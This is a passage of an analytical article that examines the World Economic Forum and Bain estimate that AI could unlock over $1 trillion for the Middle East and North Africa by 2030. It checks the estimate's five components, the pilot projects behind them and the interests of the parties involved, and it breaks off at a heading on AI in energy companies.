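# The World Economic Forum's estimate that AI could unlock over $1 trillion for the Middle East and North Africa by 2030

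## What the two reports say and who wrote them

On 14 October 2026 the World Economic Forum, a Swiss foundation best known for its yearly meeting of politicians and executives in Davos, published two reports. The first, produced with Bain & Company, an American management consultancy, is the source of the estimate that artificial intelligence could unlock more than $1 trillion for the Middle East and North Africa (MENA) by 2030. The second, written with SRMG Think, the research and advisory arm of a Saudi media group, is about the electricity and water that very large data centres need.

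The World Economic Forum's *Leaders for a Sustainable Middle East and North Africa* page gives the Bain report's English title as *Unlocking Value: AI for Resilient Growth in MENA* and the other report's as *Powering AI at Scale: Optimizing Hyperscale Data Centre Infrastructure in MENA*. According to the Forum's short description there, *Unlocking Value* is about AI in climate action and in sustainable finance, meaning loans, bonds and investment tied to environmental or social aims. Its examples are five prototypes that its authors developed with institutions in the region, for uses such as judging climate risk, financing small firms and finding partners in other sectors. The trillion-dollar estimate therefore covers AI in those two fields and leaves out other uses, such as reading hospital scans faster or answering shop customers by chatbot.

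News coverage of the figure left out some of this detail. The fullest account of the release, *تريليون دولار قيمة الذكاء الاصطناعي في المنطقة بحلول 2030* (2026) in the Dubai daily Al Bayan, describes the quantity as "economic and sustainability value". The Spanish news agency EFE, in a story ABC Color ran as *La IA podría generar más de un billón de dólares* (2026), shortened this to "economic value" but kept the important condition that the sum depends on applying AI at large scale. (A Spanish *billón* is an English trillion.) Awienat (2026), in *WEF leaders call for youth inclusion as AI investment grows in MENA*, left out both the condition and the word "sustainability". A reader who saw only the headline of Christou (2026), *AI could be worth $1 trillion to the Mena region*, could easily have taken the figure for a forecast of national income. The figure is a sum of investment raised,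 losses avoided, higher company valuations and partnership projects, so "unlocked value" is a safer name for it than "economic value".

Al Bayan lists five components:

| Component | Amount by 2030 | Kind of quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainable finance through the financial sector | $200 billion | Money that banks and investors commit |
| Sustainable investment that the public sector enables | $370 billion | Money that investors commit |
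| Long-term losses on assets avoided | $250 billion | A fall in value that does not happen |
| Higher valuations in the energy sector | About $90 billion | A rise in what companies are judged to be worth |
| Sustainable projects through partnerships between sectors | $100 billion | Project investment |

These come to $1,010 billion, hence "over $1 trillion". They are different kinds of quantity, and adding them up is not a neutral step.

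Two of the amounts were published before the report. *Could AI help the Middle East and North Africa unlock $200 billion* (Bashir, Yassine and Abulenein, 2025), an article for the Forum in October, presented the $200 billion as additional capital that could close up to 30% of a $675 billion financing gap, the difference between the investment the region needs and what it can expect without further action. *AI for sustainable development* (Alkhulaif, Yassine and Abulenein, 2025) followed in December with "up to $370 billion", but Al Bayan's list omits the "up to". *Saudi Arabia's new AI-powered sustainability platform could unlock $20 billion by 2030* (Algosair, Yassine and Abulenein, 2026) gave an earlier, smaller version of the partnership figure, for Saudi Arabia alone. It described SUSTAIN, a Saudi platform that uses AI to help organisations form partnerships for large projects. The source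 for the regional $100 billion, the $250 billion and the $90 billion is Al Bayan's account of the release.

Wissam Yassine, who leads Bain's sustainability practice in the Middle East, and Hassan Abulenein, the Forum's government lead for the region, co-wrote all three articles. Each article's third author came from an institution that also supplied a case study for the report. The $370 billion in the December article and in October's news is therefore the same estimate, and its repetition doesn't show that a second group of analysts checked it.

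### The data centre report

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software for users elsewhere. A hyperscale data centre is a very large one, usually built for a cloud or AI company, and draws tens to hundreds of megawatts of electricity or more.

The megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a site draws electricity at a given moment. Energy is the total it draws over time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A 100 MW data centre running at full capacity uses 100 MWh in an hour and 876,000 MWh in a year (8,760 hours). Planners need both numbers. A grid operator deciding whether to connect a site looks first at megawatts, because the lines, transformers and power stations must handle the highest draw. The fuel bill depends on megawatt-hours, and so does much of the water that evaporates in cooling.

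*Gigawatts for GenAI*, a write-up of a 2026 industry panel in the trade journal Capacity, puts the working capacity of data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) at a little over 370 MW, up from 170 MW a few years before. *The Future of Data Centres in the Gulf Cooperation Council*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, gives the planned size of a single project, Stargate UAE, as 5 gigawatts (5,000 MW). The Abu Dhabi company G42 leads the project, with OpenAI, Nvidia and Oracle as partners. At full size, it would have more than thirteen times the working capacity reported for the whole country.

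The SRMG Think report is about how to accommodate sites like these. Its core is a chart called the resource–intelligence matrix, which Obeid and Abulenein (2026) explained in *How the Middle East and North Africa can optimize the region's data* in May, five months before the report's release. Jessica Obeid leads SRMG Think's work on the energy transition. The matrix rates a data centre on two scales. "Energy optimization" covers where the operator gets its power and how varied and secure the sources are. "Intelligence optimization" covers how well the operator uses live data, automation and forecasts to manage its demand. A site that does badly on both is exposed to swings in energy prices and grid failures, and may no longer meet tightening efficiency standards. A site that does well on both wastes little electricity, has cooling suited to the climate and can adjust its demand when the grid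 is strained.

Most of their advice is for governments. Obeid and Abulenein want regulators to stop treating data centres as ordinary commercial customers, because one large site can destabilise a grid. They ask for better demand forecasts, live reporting of consumption and transparent rules on who pays for grid upgrades. They also want standing bodies where developers, utilities and regulators can coordinate, both routinely and in emergencies, and they recommend on-site power plants to get around slow grid connections. The emphasis at the release was on a more positive point, that by the report's figures the region can connect new data centres to the grid years sooner than some mature markets.

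None of the five components in the Bain report is revenue from data centres, so the two reports are less closely linked than the joint release suggests. AI tools need computing power, but the computers can be outside the region. A bank in Amman can rent them in Frankfurt, unless the law requires it to keep its data in Jordan. A long delay in building Gulf data centres would hurt the Gulf's plans to sell computing power to the world before it affected most of the estimated $1 trillion.

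### The release in Dubai

The Forum released both reports during the inaugural Annual Meeting of Global Future Leaders, which Christou announced in *Future leaders to convene in Dubai to tackle the next generation's challenges* (2026). The meeting ran from 13 to 15 October at Madinat Jumeirah, a resort in Dubai. The UAE government organised it with the Forum, in cooperation with the Dubai Future Foundation, according to Emarat Al Youm's *الإمارات تجمع قادة العالم لتحويل التحديات إلى فرص للنمو* (2026). Al Bayan's *دبي تستشرف مستقبل العالم بمشاركة 700 قائد وخبير من 90 دولة* (2026) reports that more than 700 leaders and experts from 90 countries took part.

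Al Bayan carried statements from all three organisations. Maroun Kairouz, a managing director of the Forum, said that the region has the resources, investment capacity and ambition to become a global centre of AI-driven growth if it develops its data centre infrastructure and supports its energy and water systems. Christophe De Vusser, who heads Bain worldwide, said that AI's opportunities for growth and innovation come with difficulties over energy costs and risk, and he pointed to the region's energy and its position between world markets. Nidaa Al-Mubarak, the managing director of SRMG Think, said that the region is well placed to lead the next generation of digital infrastructure and that the opportunity lies in combining smart infrastructure with careful use of resources.

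On launch day, the three speakers talked about the region's promise. In Al Bayan's account, none of them explained how the analysts arrived at the trillion-dollar estimate or what the analysts assumed would have happened without AI.

Natalie Pierce heads the Forum's Global Shapers, a network of young leaders. She told Awienat that young people need skills for the future and entry-level posts so that they can get a first job. The five components do not include jobs or wages.

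### What each party has at stake

The World Economic Forum publishes this work through Leaders for a Sustainable MENA, a group of government and business leaders that has also issued reports on carbon markets, low-carbon hydrogen and corporate environmental reporting. The Forum lists "accelerating the deployment of high-impact AI use cases" among the group's aims, so the group reporting what AI could be worth also works to spread it.

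Bain is a consulting firm with offices in 65 cities, according to the World Economic Forum's *Bain & Company* profile, and it sells advice on both of the report's subjects, AI and sustainability. Yassine runs its sustainability practice in the Middle East. Florian Mueller heads its AI business for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026). The World Economic Forum's *New Research Charts Path for MENA to Meet Mounting Global Sustainability Demands* (2024) announced an earlier joint report by Bain and the Forum, which urged companies in the region to improve their sustainability performance. The ministries and companies that read such reports are also potential clients for Bain.

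Bain also produces less optimistic figures. Two weeks before the Dubai meeting, The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported the firm's global analysis of what the industry must earn to justify its data centres. Yearly spending on AI infrastructure could reach $1.5 trillion by 2031. That analysis works out the revenue needed to cover the industry's costs, whereas the MENA estimate is based on what potential uses of AI could bring in if they spread. The MENA approach is the more hopeful of the two, whoever uses it.

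SRMG, the Saudi Research and Media Group, owns Arab News and other titles. Its chief executive, Jomana Al-Rashid, was already promoting AI's economic value in 2023. Arab News' *AI to contribute $160bn to Saudi economy by 2030, says SRMG CEO* (2023) reports that she gave this figure at an investment conference in Riyadh and cited work by the accountancy firm PwC. The group now advises on the region's data centre expansion through SRMG Think and reports on it through its newspapers. Arab News, which published Awienat's article, was one of the papers that repeated the trillion-dollar estimate.

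Al Bayan names four institutions behind the case studies: First Abu Dhabi Bank, the Abu Dhabi state oil company ADNOC, Bahrain's Ministry of Sustainable Development and the Saudi Ministry of Economy and Planning. First Abu Dhabi Bank had assets of $366 billion in mid-2025, according to the World Economic Forum's *First Abu Dhabi Bank* profile, and a bank of that size stands to arrange a good part of any growth in sustainable lending. ADNOC belongs to the energy sector, whose valuations are supposed to rise. Noor Ali Alkhulaif, the Bahraini minister who co-wrote the article containing the $370 billion figure, also runs the Bahrain Economic Development Board, which works to attract investors. Hajar Algosair, the Saudi co-author, works for the ministry that supplied the Saudi case.

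No party to the estimate stood to lose anything from a large number, which is a good reason to judge it by the method behind each component rather than by the names on the cover. None of this makes the number wrong, and these institutions know their own tools better than an outsider could.

### The region behind the total

The four institutions are from the UAE, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia. *AI could unlock $1tn for Mena by 2030* (2026), an article in MEED, a business magazine that covers the Gulf, calls them "Gulf entities" that "pilot" AI tools, and its summary of the report stresses a wide gap between ambition and adoption. The $1 trillion estimate, however, covers all of MENA.

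Most definitions of MENA cover the region from Morocco to Iran, but institutions define it differently. The World Bank, as reported in The National's *Gulf states must fast track AI and reforms to sustain growth* (2025), groups the Middle East and North Africa with Afghanistan and Pakistan, and Pakistan alone adds more than 240 million people. Al Bayan doesn't list the countries included in the trillion-dollar estimate, so comparing it with other regional totals requires some guesswork.

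However MENA is defined, its countries differ greatly in wealth and stability. The six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE) have large incomes from oil and gas, relatively small populations and state investment funds that can pay for data centres outright. *How diversification in the Middle East is powering growth* (Di Battista, 2025) lists AI and digital infrastructure, along with renewable energy, among the main investments governments are using to try to broaden their economies. Egypt has more people than all six Gulf states together but far less income per head. Yemen, Syria and Libya have been through years of war. At a meeting covered by the World Economic Forum (2024), one speaker called MENA "a two-speed region" and described trade among its countries as "anaemic".

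Almost all of the MENA total could therefore arise in the Gulf. The five components divide the money by type, not by country, so a finance ministry in Cairo or Rabat cannot work out its own share from them. The only national figure in the Forum's earlier articles is the $20 billion for Saudi Arabia, which covers only partnerships.

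## Checking the finance, public investment and partnership figures

The components for bank finance, public investment and partnerships come to $670 billion, about two-thirds of the total. Each traces to an article about one trial tool that Bain and the Forum developed with a single bank or ministry. For most of the $670 billion, the analysts seem to have estimated how much investment the region lacks and assigned a share of it to AI, rather than measuring what each tool achieved and scaling up the result to fit the region.

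### The two financing gaps

A financing gap is the difference between an estimated cost and an estimate of the money available to cover it. BCG, a rival of Bain's, gives an example for the UAE. Standard Chartered, a British bank, estimated that the country needs $680 billion of investment to reach net zero, when it removes as much greenhouse gas from the air as it emits. The UAE had committed $163 billion, which leaves a gap of $517 billion.

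Both inputs depend heavily on judgement. The cost depends on the goal. HSBC's *financing a green transition in the middle east* gives a shortfall of $230 billion a year for the Arab world, but this is for meeting the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty and hunger. For net zero, the International Energy Agency puts the Middle East's needs in clean energy and grids at over $100 billion a year by 2030, as Khaleej Times reports in *UAE, Saudi Arabia drive $35b Mena green finance surge*. The money that will arrive anyway is even harder to estimate, because the analyst has to guess what governments, banks and companies will do for years ahead.

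Bain makes these estimates with its proprietary Transition Finance model, which produces two gaps for MENA up to 2030. Bashir and colleagues use a gap of $675 billion, which they derive from the total investment needed for net zero and the share that banks would finance. Alkhulaif and colleagues use $830 billion, which covers every kind of investment, including bank finance. The $675 billion gap therefore seems to be part of the $830 billion gap, so adding shares of both may count some of the same money twice.

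The regional figures don't closely match the model's global results, some of which are public. SDG News' *Banks to play a pivotal role in the low-carbon transition* gives a global requirement of $1.4 trillion a year through 2030, with up to $600 billion from banks, $430 billion from industry and $350 billion from governments. Banks therefore supply about 43% of the money globally, but in MENA the bank gap is 81% of the full gap. Gulf governments and state companies may have already committed most of their share, leaving mainly the banks' share, or the analysts may have defined "bank finance" differently, but an outsider can't tell which.

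Bashir and colleagues write that AI could help unlock over $600 billion a year worldwide in additional financing for net-zero projects. Bain's earlier announcement gave roughly the same figure for banks' whole contribution to the transition, with or without AI. The two figures may come from separate calculations. But if the later article reused Bain's figure, it credits AI with everything banks were expected to contribute.

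Treating a share of a gap as a forecast also gives odd results. If governments in the region cut their planned spending on renewable energy by $100 billion, Bain's larger gap would widen from $830 billion to $930 billion, and 45% of it would rise by $45 billion. AI would appear to unlock more money, although nobody had improved the software or found a new use for it. A forecast would be based on how many organisations will use the tools, how many extra projects each will start and what those projects cost. The $200 billion and $370 billion are better read as targets, since closing 30% of the gap is a reasonable aim for a government.

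### First Abu Dhabi Bank: finding clients for sustainable loans

The bank's project with Bain and the Forum began with workshops where staff from different departments listed possible uses for AI and chose one to build. The prototype searches market news and company announcements, compares what it finds with the bank's own criteria for sustainable finance, and picks out organisations that may need such finance in future. For example, if a cement maker announces that it will replace a kiln, the software can infer that the new kiln would burn less fuel, connect this with other news about the company and flag it as a lead, even if the announcement doesn't mention emissions or loans. A banker then decides whether to call the company.

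Bashir and colleagues report that in the trial the tool helped staff gather data and pursue early leads, often ones that had been too subtle to spot before. Their figures are projections from what they call a preliminary assessment of the next five years. They estimate a return of roughly 50 to 135 times the cost, 3.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide avoided and about 50,000 new jobs. They do not say how many leads the tool found or how many loans followed.

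The return is the most striking of these figures, but it means less than it seems to. Bain calculated it from the bank's confidential revenue and costs, counting higher productivity, more lending and better margins. Software costs little compared with the size of a bank's loan book, so a small improvement across a large business can produce a very large multiple. In an invented example, a tool helps a bank arrange $6.7 billion of deals, and the bank earns 1% on them, or $67 million. If the tool cost between $0.5 million and $1.3 million, the return would be 50 to 135 times. The multiple can't be applied to the region, because it compares the bank's revenue with the cost of the software and leaves out what the financed projects cost or earn.

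The $6.7 billion in that example comes from the jobs figure. The authors obtained the 50,000 jobs by assuming that every million invested in energy efficiency and renewables creates 7.5 jobs, which implies an investment of about 6,670 million. They don't name the currency. Dollars are more likely, since every other sum in the article is in dollars, but a bank in Abu Dhabi keeps its accounts in dirhams, which are worth about 27 US cents each.

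| Check | If the million is in dollars | If the million is in dirhams |
|---|---|---|
| Deals implied by 50,000 jobs | $6.7 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Pilots of that size needed to reach $200 billion | 30 | 110 |
| CO2 avoided per $1 million in the pilot | 570 tonnes | 2,100 tonnes |
| CO2 avoided per $1 million in the regional figure | 300 tonnes | 300 tonnes |

The pilot's own figure amounts to $1.3 billion of deals a year, which is believable for a bank with assets of $366 billion. The regional figure is harder to believe. Thirty banks of that size would have combined assets of $11 trillion, about three times the yearly output of the Middle East, which PwC's *The region is transforming and the world is watching* puts at $3.57 trillion. Smaller banks could reach the regional figure only if the tool brought them far more business, relative to their size, than it is expected to bring First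 Abu Dhabi Bank.

The carbon figures support the same conclusion. Bashir and colleagues expect the extra finance to avoid more than 60 million tonnes of CO2 across the region, about 16 times the pilot's saving. But 16 times the value of the pilot's deals would be around $105 billion, not the regional sum of $200 billion. There may be a good reason for the difference. For example, regional lending might include more water projects, which save less carbon per dollar, or many of the deals might come too late in the decade to save much before 2030. Either way, the analysts must have used something other than the pilot to reach the regional sum.

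The sustainable finance figure assumes "90-98% growth in adoption rates of AI" across the region's market, which can mean at least two things. If the share of the market that uses AI rises by 90 to 98 percentage points, almost every lender has to go from no use to regular use by 2030. If the adoption rate grows by 90 to 98% of its starting value, it nearly doubles, from 20% to 39% for instance, which is a far weaker condition. Neither version gives a dollar amount without an estimate of how much more a lender with AI will lend than one without it, and the paper omits that estimate.

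A third possibility is that the finance itself nearly doubles. Bashir and colleagues put sustainable finance in MENA at about 1% of GDP, or about $36 billion a year using PwC's GDP figure. Growth of 90 to 98% would add $32 billion to $35 billion a year, or $160 billion to $175 billion over five years, and some growth in GDP would bring the total close to $200 billion. This is a guess at the method, and PwC's definition of the Middle East may leave out much of North Africa. Still, it shows how large the claim is, since AI tools would have to about double the flow of sustainable finance, starting almost at once.

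Spread over five years, the $675 billion gap is $135 billion a year, or 3.8% of GDP. Adding that to the present 1% would bring the region's average over the period to 4.8%, slightly above the 4.6% cited for the European Union. The region is now at less than a quarter of the European level.

### Would the bank have found the deals anyway?

The $200 billion is supposed to be additional to the sustainable finance that would happen without the tool, and the market was already growing fast. Entarabi's *MENA Sustainable Finance Market Hits $35.1 billion Led by Financials and Energy*, citing a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis, reports that green-labelled finance, the largest part of the market, rose by 60% in 2025 to $25.8 billion. First Abu Dhabi Bank was already among the leading lenders and arrangers.

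The whole market was worth $35.1 billion in 2025. If it stayed at that level for five years, it would supply $175 billion. If it grew by 27% a year, less than half the recent pace of its green part, it would supply $380 billion, or $205 billion more. Ordinary growth could therefore produce the entire $200 billion. Nobody could tell from the 2030 total how much was due to AI unless the analysts had written down beforehand what they expected without it.

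According to KPMG's *the sustainable finance imperative*, the UAE Banks Federation announced a plan at COP28, the 2023 UN climate conference in Dubai, to mobilise more than 1 trillion dirhams ($270 billion) in sustainable finance by 2030. This is more than AI is supposed to add in all of MENA. Over seven years, it comes to about $39 billion a year from one country, which is more than Bloomberg Intelligence counted for the whole region in 2025. Either the banks are well behind or, more probably, they count many loans that Bloomberg's total leaves out. With definitions this loose, a bank can increase its sustainable finance by relabelling loans it would have made anyway, and software that compares deals with a list of criteria would be very good at finding them.

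Some of the deals a bank wins with the software may also be ones that rivals would otherwise have won. A company that announces a solar plant is usually looking for money already, and other banks can read the announcement too. If the software gets First Abu Dhabi Bank to the client a week before a rival, the bank gains a deal without any gain to the region, but Bain's return on investment would include that deal in full. If thirty banks bought the same tool, they would be scanning the same announcements for the same clients, and a growing share of each bank's gain would be business lost by another.

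Some deals would be new. A mid-sized manufacturer might not know that its planned equipment qualifies for cheaper finance, and a call from the bank could persuade it to buy the more efficient model. Bashir and colleagues also expect faster scoring and risk analysis once a lead exists, and better detection of clients who could use a larger loan later. Faster analysis could make small deals worth a bank's time, which would add to the total. Estimating the regional effect requires knowing the share of deals that are new in this sense. That share could be 10% or 60%, and the pilot's published results aren't enough to tell which is closer.

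### Bahrain: a sustainability score for small firms

Bahrain's project also began with a workshop, for more than 30 people from 16 government bodies. They identified four promising uses of AI, including setting national sustainability targets and estimating the effects of policies. The ministry then built a prototype for one of them, SME SMART, short for Sustainability Maturity Assessment and Readiness Tool. (SMEs are small and medium-sized enterprises.)

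The owner of a small firm fills in a short questionnaire. An AI system assesses the answers against LEAD, a Bain framework for working sustainability into a company's strategy and operations, and scores the firm's progress. It then writes a report recommending next steps. For example, a bakery might learn that it should start recording its electricity use before it applies for a green loan. Any economic value comes later, when the owner acts on the advice and a lender or investor takes notice.

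Alkhulaif and colleagues estimate that firms acting on the recommendations could together gain up to $17 million in valuation by 2030. They describe this as a proprietary calculation based on the number of small firms in Bahrain and assumptions about how many will take part. They also say every $1 invested in the tool would mobilise $3. They report no change in the valuation, borrowing or energy use of any firm that has tried it.

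A gain of $17 million is small, even for Bahrain. *SMEs Development Board (SDB) Statistics* (2025), from Bahrain's Ministry of Industry and Commerce, counts 85,700 commercial registrations held by small and medium-sized firms. The gain comes to about $200 per registration, or about $20,000 if only one in a hundred took part and benefited. The higher figure would matter more to those firms, but the total gain to the country would be the same. Because the estimate is modest, it is easier to believe than most of the others.

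The $370 billion appears in the same article and is about 22,000 times the pilot's $17 million gain. No reasonable scaling connects the two. Bahrain has a little over 1% of the region's output, so scaling the gain by GDP would give less than $2 billion. At the pilot's return of $3 for every $1, the region would have to spend $123 billion on questionnaires and similar tools to mobilise $370 billion. The two amounts also measure different things, since the pilot's gain is a rise in what firms are worth and the $370 billion is money that investors commit.

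Alkhulaif and colleagues present the $370 billion as about 45% of the $830 billion gap, and don't claim to have calculated it by scaling up the pilot. They expect AI tools to mobilise the money at four steps of the investment process. They rate AI's effect as medium at the first two steps, where governments set targets and look for investable projects. They rate it as high at the third, where officials handle procurement and match investors with projects, and at the fourth, where results are measured and reported. These ratings are plausible, because procurement and reporting involve a lot of paperwork, much of which software can now do. But the article does not explain how these qualitative ratings produce a figure of 45%.

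For AI tools to close 45% of the gap, problems of information and coordination would also have to hold back nearly half of the missing investment. AI can help when investors can't find projects or don't trust the data. But other projects fail because subsidised fuel makes solar power look expensive, or because foreign investors fear a devaluation. Better reporting on a wind farm in Egypt, for example, wouldn't protect its owner from a fall in the Egyptian pound. The authors may believe that information and coordination matter this much, but they don't argue for it, though it would be the most important assumption in the largest component of the trillion.

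Bahrain also has other ways of helping small firms raise money, so they would have had some help anyway. In February 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Commerce, which keeps the registrations, announced a credit rating platform with Benefit, which runs the country's credit bureau (*Ministry of Industry and Commerce Launches the Credit Rating Platform*, 2026). Each company gets one free rating a year, according to the Bahraini news site GDN Online. The Bahrain Development Bank also has a new fund for small firms, according to the business news site TradeArabia. If lending to small firms rises by 2030, these may each be partly responsible. The rating platform may contribute the most, since a lender usually cares more about whether a firm pays its bills than about how mature its sustainability strategy is.

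There are other tools like SME SMART. Responsible Us' *Bain & WGS Launch AI Tool to Boost Sustainability Goals* describes the Sustainability Readiness Tool, which Bain launched with the World Governments Summit, a yearly conference in Dubai. It lets an organisation compare itself with others, such as First Abu Dhabi Bank and the Saudi power developer Acwa Power, and decide what to improve first. A questionnaire with a fixed scoring table, the kind consultants have used for decades, would also give a small firm much of the same benefit. AI adds a tailored report at almost no cost per firm. That could be a real gain for a country with tens of thousands of small firms and few consultants who would work for them, but it is smaller than the value of the whole exercise.

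### Saudi Arabia: matching partners for projects

The Saudi Ministry of Economy and Planning wanted a network to connect government bodies, companies, universities and charities working on sustainable development. Algosair and colleagues describe how the ministry, the Forum and Bain developed SUSTAIN, an AI platform for this network, through consultations and eight weeks of concentrated development.

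Each organisation creates a profile, which the platform verifies. A project's owner posts a listing in a standard format, with the project's aims and what it needs from a partner. The AI agent searches the profiles, proposes suitable partners to the owner and puts them in touch. A town that wants to reuse its waste water could find an engineering firm, a university laboratory and a lender this way. The people involved still have to agree on terms, get permits and raise the money.

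The authors put the value of the partnerships at up to $20 billion in Saudi Arabia and $100 billion in MENA by 2030, so the regional figure was also in circulation before the October report. They call both figures "high-level estimates building on historical data" and assume a platform that is "functioning optimally", but they do not say which historical data they used. They could have built such an estimate by adding up the value of past partnerships, projecting it forward to 2030 and assuming that a certain share will pass through the platform. That total would include business that would have happened without the platform, so it would not measure how much business the platform creates.

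Suppose SUSTAIN matches a $500 million recycling plant with an operator in two months, and a tender would have taken eight months to find the same one. The platform has saved six months, which might be worth several million dollars, but the partnership figure would include the full $500 million. If the plant would never have found an operator otherwise, $500 million is closer to the value the platform added, although even then the investors and the operator could fairly claim most of the credit.

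Large projects are the most likely to find partners without help. A $2 billion solar farm in Saudi Arabia attracts major developers from around the world when the tender opens. A small company with a new way to treat salty water, or a university group with no contacts in the ministry, has much more to gain from an introduction. A total in dollars will therefore consist mainly of large projects, even though the platform probably makes the most difference to the smallest ones.

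The regional figure of $100 billion is five times the Saudi one. Saudi Arabia produces between a quarter and a third of the region's output, depending on how the region is defined, so scaling by GDP would give $60 billion to $80 billion. The $100 billion figure is not far above this, and it is the only one of the three regional figures that is clearly related to a national one. However, the estimate depends on other governments adopting the approach. Algosair and colleagues say they designed it so that other countries could adapt it, but this does not mean that any has agreed to. A matching platform is also of little use until many organisations have joined, and each new country would have to build up its own membership or open its projects to foreign partners.

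Time is also short. In January, the Saudi ministry said in *Ministry of Economy and Planning announces that it will launch the SUSTAIN* (2026) that it would release a test version during the year. In May, the law firm CMS still described the launch as upcoming in *Saudi Arabia Prepares 2026 Launch of AI-Powered Sustainability Platform* (2026). The region would then need to form $25 billion of partnerships through such platforms every year from 2027 to 2030.

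### The case for better matching and data

None of this makes the tools a bad idea. The three articles' claim that missing information stops investment is right, and the reasoning behind it is old and sound. A lender who can't tell a careful borrower from a reckless one has to charge both for the risk or turn both away. Checking a $200,000 loan can take nearly as much work as checking a $20 million one, so banks neglect small clients even when many would repay. If software cuts the cost of the check by nine-tenths, some of those loans become profitable for the first time, and they are fully additional because no bank would have made them otherwise.

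The same reasoning applies to Bahrain's credit platform. Abdulwahid Al Janahi, Benefit's chief executive, said at the launch that it lets lenders direct money more efficiently to creditworthy businesses, and GDN Online lists a smaller "information gap" among the benefits for lenders. Bashir and colleagues name similar obstacles in sustainable finance, such as scattered data and unclear risk models. A green loan requires more information than an ordinary one because the bank has to show what the money achieved as well as whether the borrower can repay. A small firm has a better chance of getting one if it can produce this evidence automatically.

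The mechanism is strongest for small firms and small projects, but the Bahraini pilot, which targets these, has the smallest figure. For the figure to rise from millions to hundreds of billions, AI would have to change decisions about power stations, desalination plants and railways. Ministries and banks already spend heavily on information about these, so a better search tool adds less to what they know.

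### Results since the pilots

By October 2026, a year had passed since the article on First Abu Dhabi Bank and ten months since the one on Bahrain. The World Economic Forum still calls the tools prototypes. Al Bayan's account of the release repeats the earlier amounts but mentions no loan that the bank made because of the software, no Bahraini firm that raised money with its score and no partnership formed through SUSTAIN. A year is not long for a bank to turn a lead into a signed deal for a power plant, so the lack of results is weak evidence against the tools. Without results, though, the regional estimates still rest on the same assumptions as when they first appeared.

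The institutions could check much of this at little cost. First Abu Dhabi Bank could give the software to half of its teams for a year, compare the new clients each half brings in, and check which of those clients had already approached another bank. Before showing any matches, the Saudi ministry could ask each project's owner which partners they already had in mind. Bahrain has the easiest test, because it has many small firms and its tool costs little to offer. It could choose at random which applicants receive the report first, then use the credit bureau's records a year later to see whether they had borrowed more or on better terms than the firms still waiting.

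## Checking the energy figures

The two remaining components are $250 billion in avoided long-term losses on assets and about $90 billion in higher valuations in the energy sector. They are harder to check than the other three, each of which had its own article. Yassine's author page at the World Economic Forum shows no such article with ADNOC, whose case study is the most likely basis for both figures.

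The number of prototypes supports this guess, since there are five prototypes but only four institutions. If the bank and the two ministries each account for one prototype and one component, two prototypes and two components are left for ADNOC. A climate-risk tool would fit the avoided losses. The World Economic Forum also lists "ESG performance" among the uses, meaning a company's record on environmental, social and governance matters. An ESG tool would fit the higher valuations, since some investors pay more for companies with a good record. The match isn't certain, because Bahrain's questionnaire for small firms could also count as an ESG tool.

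### What the $250 billion could mean

Al Bayan applies the words "energy sector" only to the $90 billion, so the $250 billion may also cover ports, hotels or homes. It doesn't list the assets, the cause of the losses or the period over which they would occur. It is unclear whether 2030 is the end of that period or only the year by which organisations would have the tools, with most of the losses coming decades later. The public accounts also don't establish whether the losses would come from physical climate damage, falling demand for oil and gas, or equipment failure, and the figure would mean something very different in each case.

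Climate damage is the most likely, given the climate-risk prototype. ADNOC reports that trial risk assessments at selected sites in 2025 covered hazards such as extreme heat, flash floods, dust and rising seas. The company uses scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, and is starting to use the results in its maintenance and investment plans. According to Abu Dhabi Sustainability Week, the more sophisticated software products estimate the minimum, average and maximum loss that an owner can expect on an asset from such hazards.

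The result depends heavily on the period. If a substation worth $100 million has a 2% chance each year of a flood that would destroy half its value, the expected loss is $1 million a year, or $4 million from 2027 to 2030 and $25 million over 25 years. Discounting future losses at 8% a year, because money later is worth less than money now, reduces the $25 million to about $11 million. Any of these three totals could go into a regional figure. The software also doesn't prevent flooding by itself, so the cost of building a flood wall should be subtracted from the gain.

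Whether the $250 billion looks plausible depends on how climate damage is measured. TradeArabia, citing the reinsurer Munich Re, puts worldwide losses from natural catastrophes at about $320 billion in 2024. The Middle East produces about 3% of the world's output, so its proportional share would be roughly $10 billion a year, and AI would have to prevent every such loss for 25 years to save $250 billion. But catastrophe figures leave out slower harm from heat and water shortage. PwC's *Strategic AI adoption and climate resilience could add US$232 billion* includes this harm, and in its model climate risks cut the region's growth to 2035 from 41.8% to 27.9%. That is about $500 billion less output in 2035 alone. Damage on that scale would probably take well over $1 trillion off the value of the region's assets, and AI would need to prevent only a modest part of it to save $250 billion.

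If the losses come from falling demand instead, the $250 billion is about stranded assets, which lose their value early because the market or the law has changed. An example is an oil field that its owner abandons with oil still in the ground. AI can't make anyone buy more oil, but it could warn a company against building a refinery that would close after ten years, and the company could put the money to better use. It could also prompt the company to sell the refinery in time, but the buyer would then take the loss, and if the buyer is also from the region, the region would still bear it.

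Gulf producers are less exposed to outright stranding than most. PwC's *Middle East EUR CEOs drive long-term value in a connected energy future* argues that their low costs make them long-term suppliers of choice. But they could still lose a lot of money if prices fall. A field that produces oil for $15 a barrel stays open if the price falls from $70 to $40, but its margin drops from $55 to $25. A country selling ten million barrels a day, roughly Saudi Arabia's output in a normal year, would lose about $110 billion a year. The $250 billion equals a little over two years of that lost income for one country, and it isn't obvious how software would recover it.

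Equipment failure is the cause that AI can do most about. If a $20 million compressor with a working life of 20 years breaks down after 12, the owner loses about $8 million of its value, plus the income from the days when the plant is idle. A warning a month earlier might reduce this to a $200,000 repair. These savings are easy to count and begin at once, but they are too small to explain the figure, at least by 2030. JPT's *ADNOC Board Greenlights $150-Billion Investment* gives ADNOC's planned spending for 2026 to 2030, including $50 billion in Canada. To reach the figure, AI would have to save equipment worth considerably more than everything ADNOC plans to invest in over those five years.

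### What AI does in an energy company

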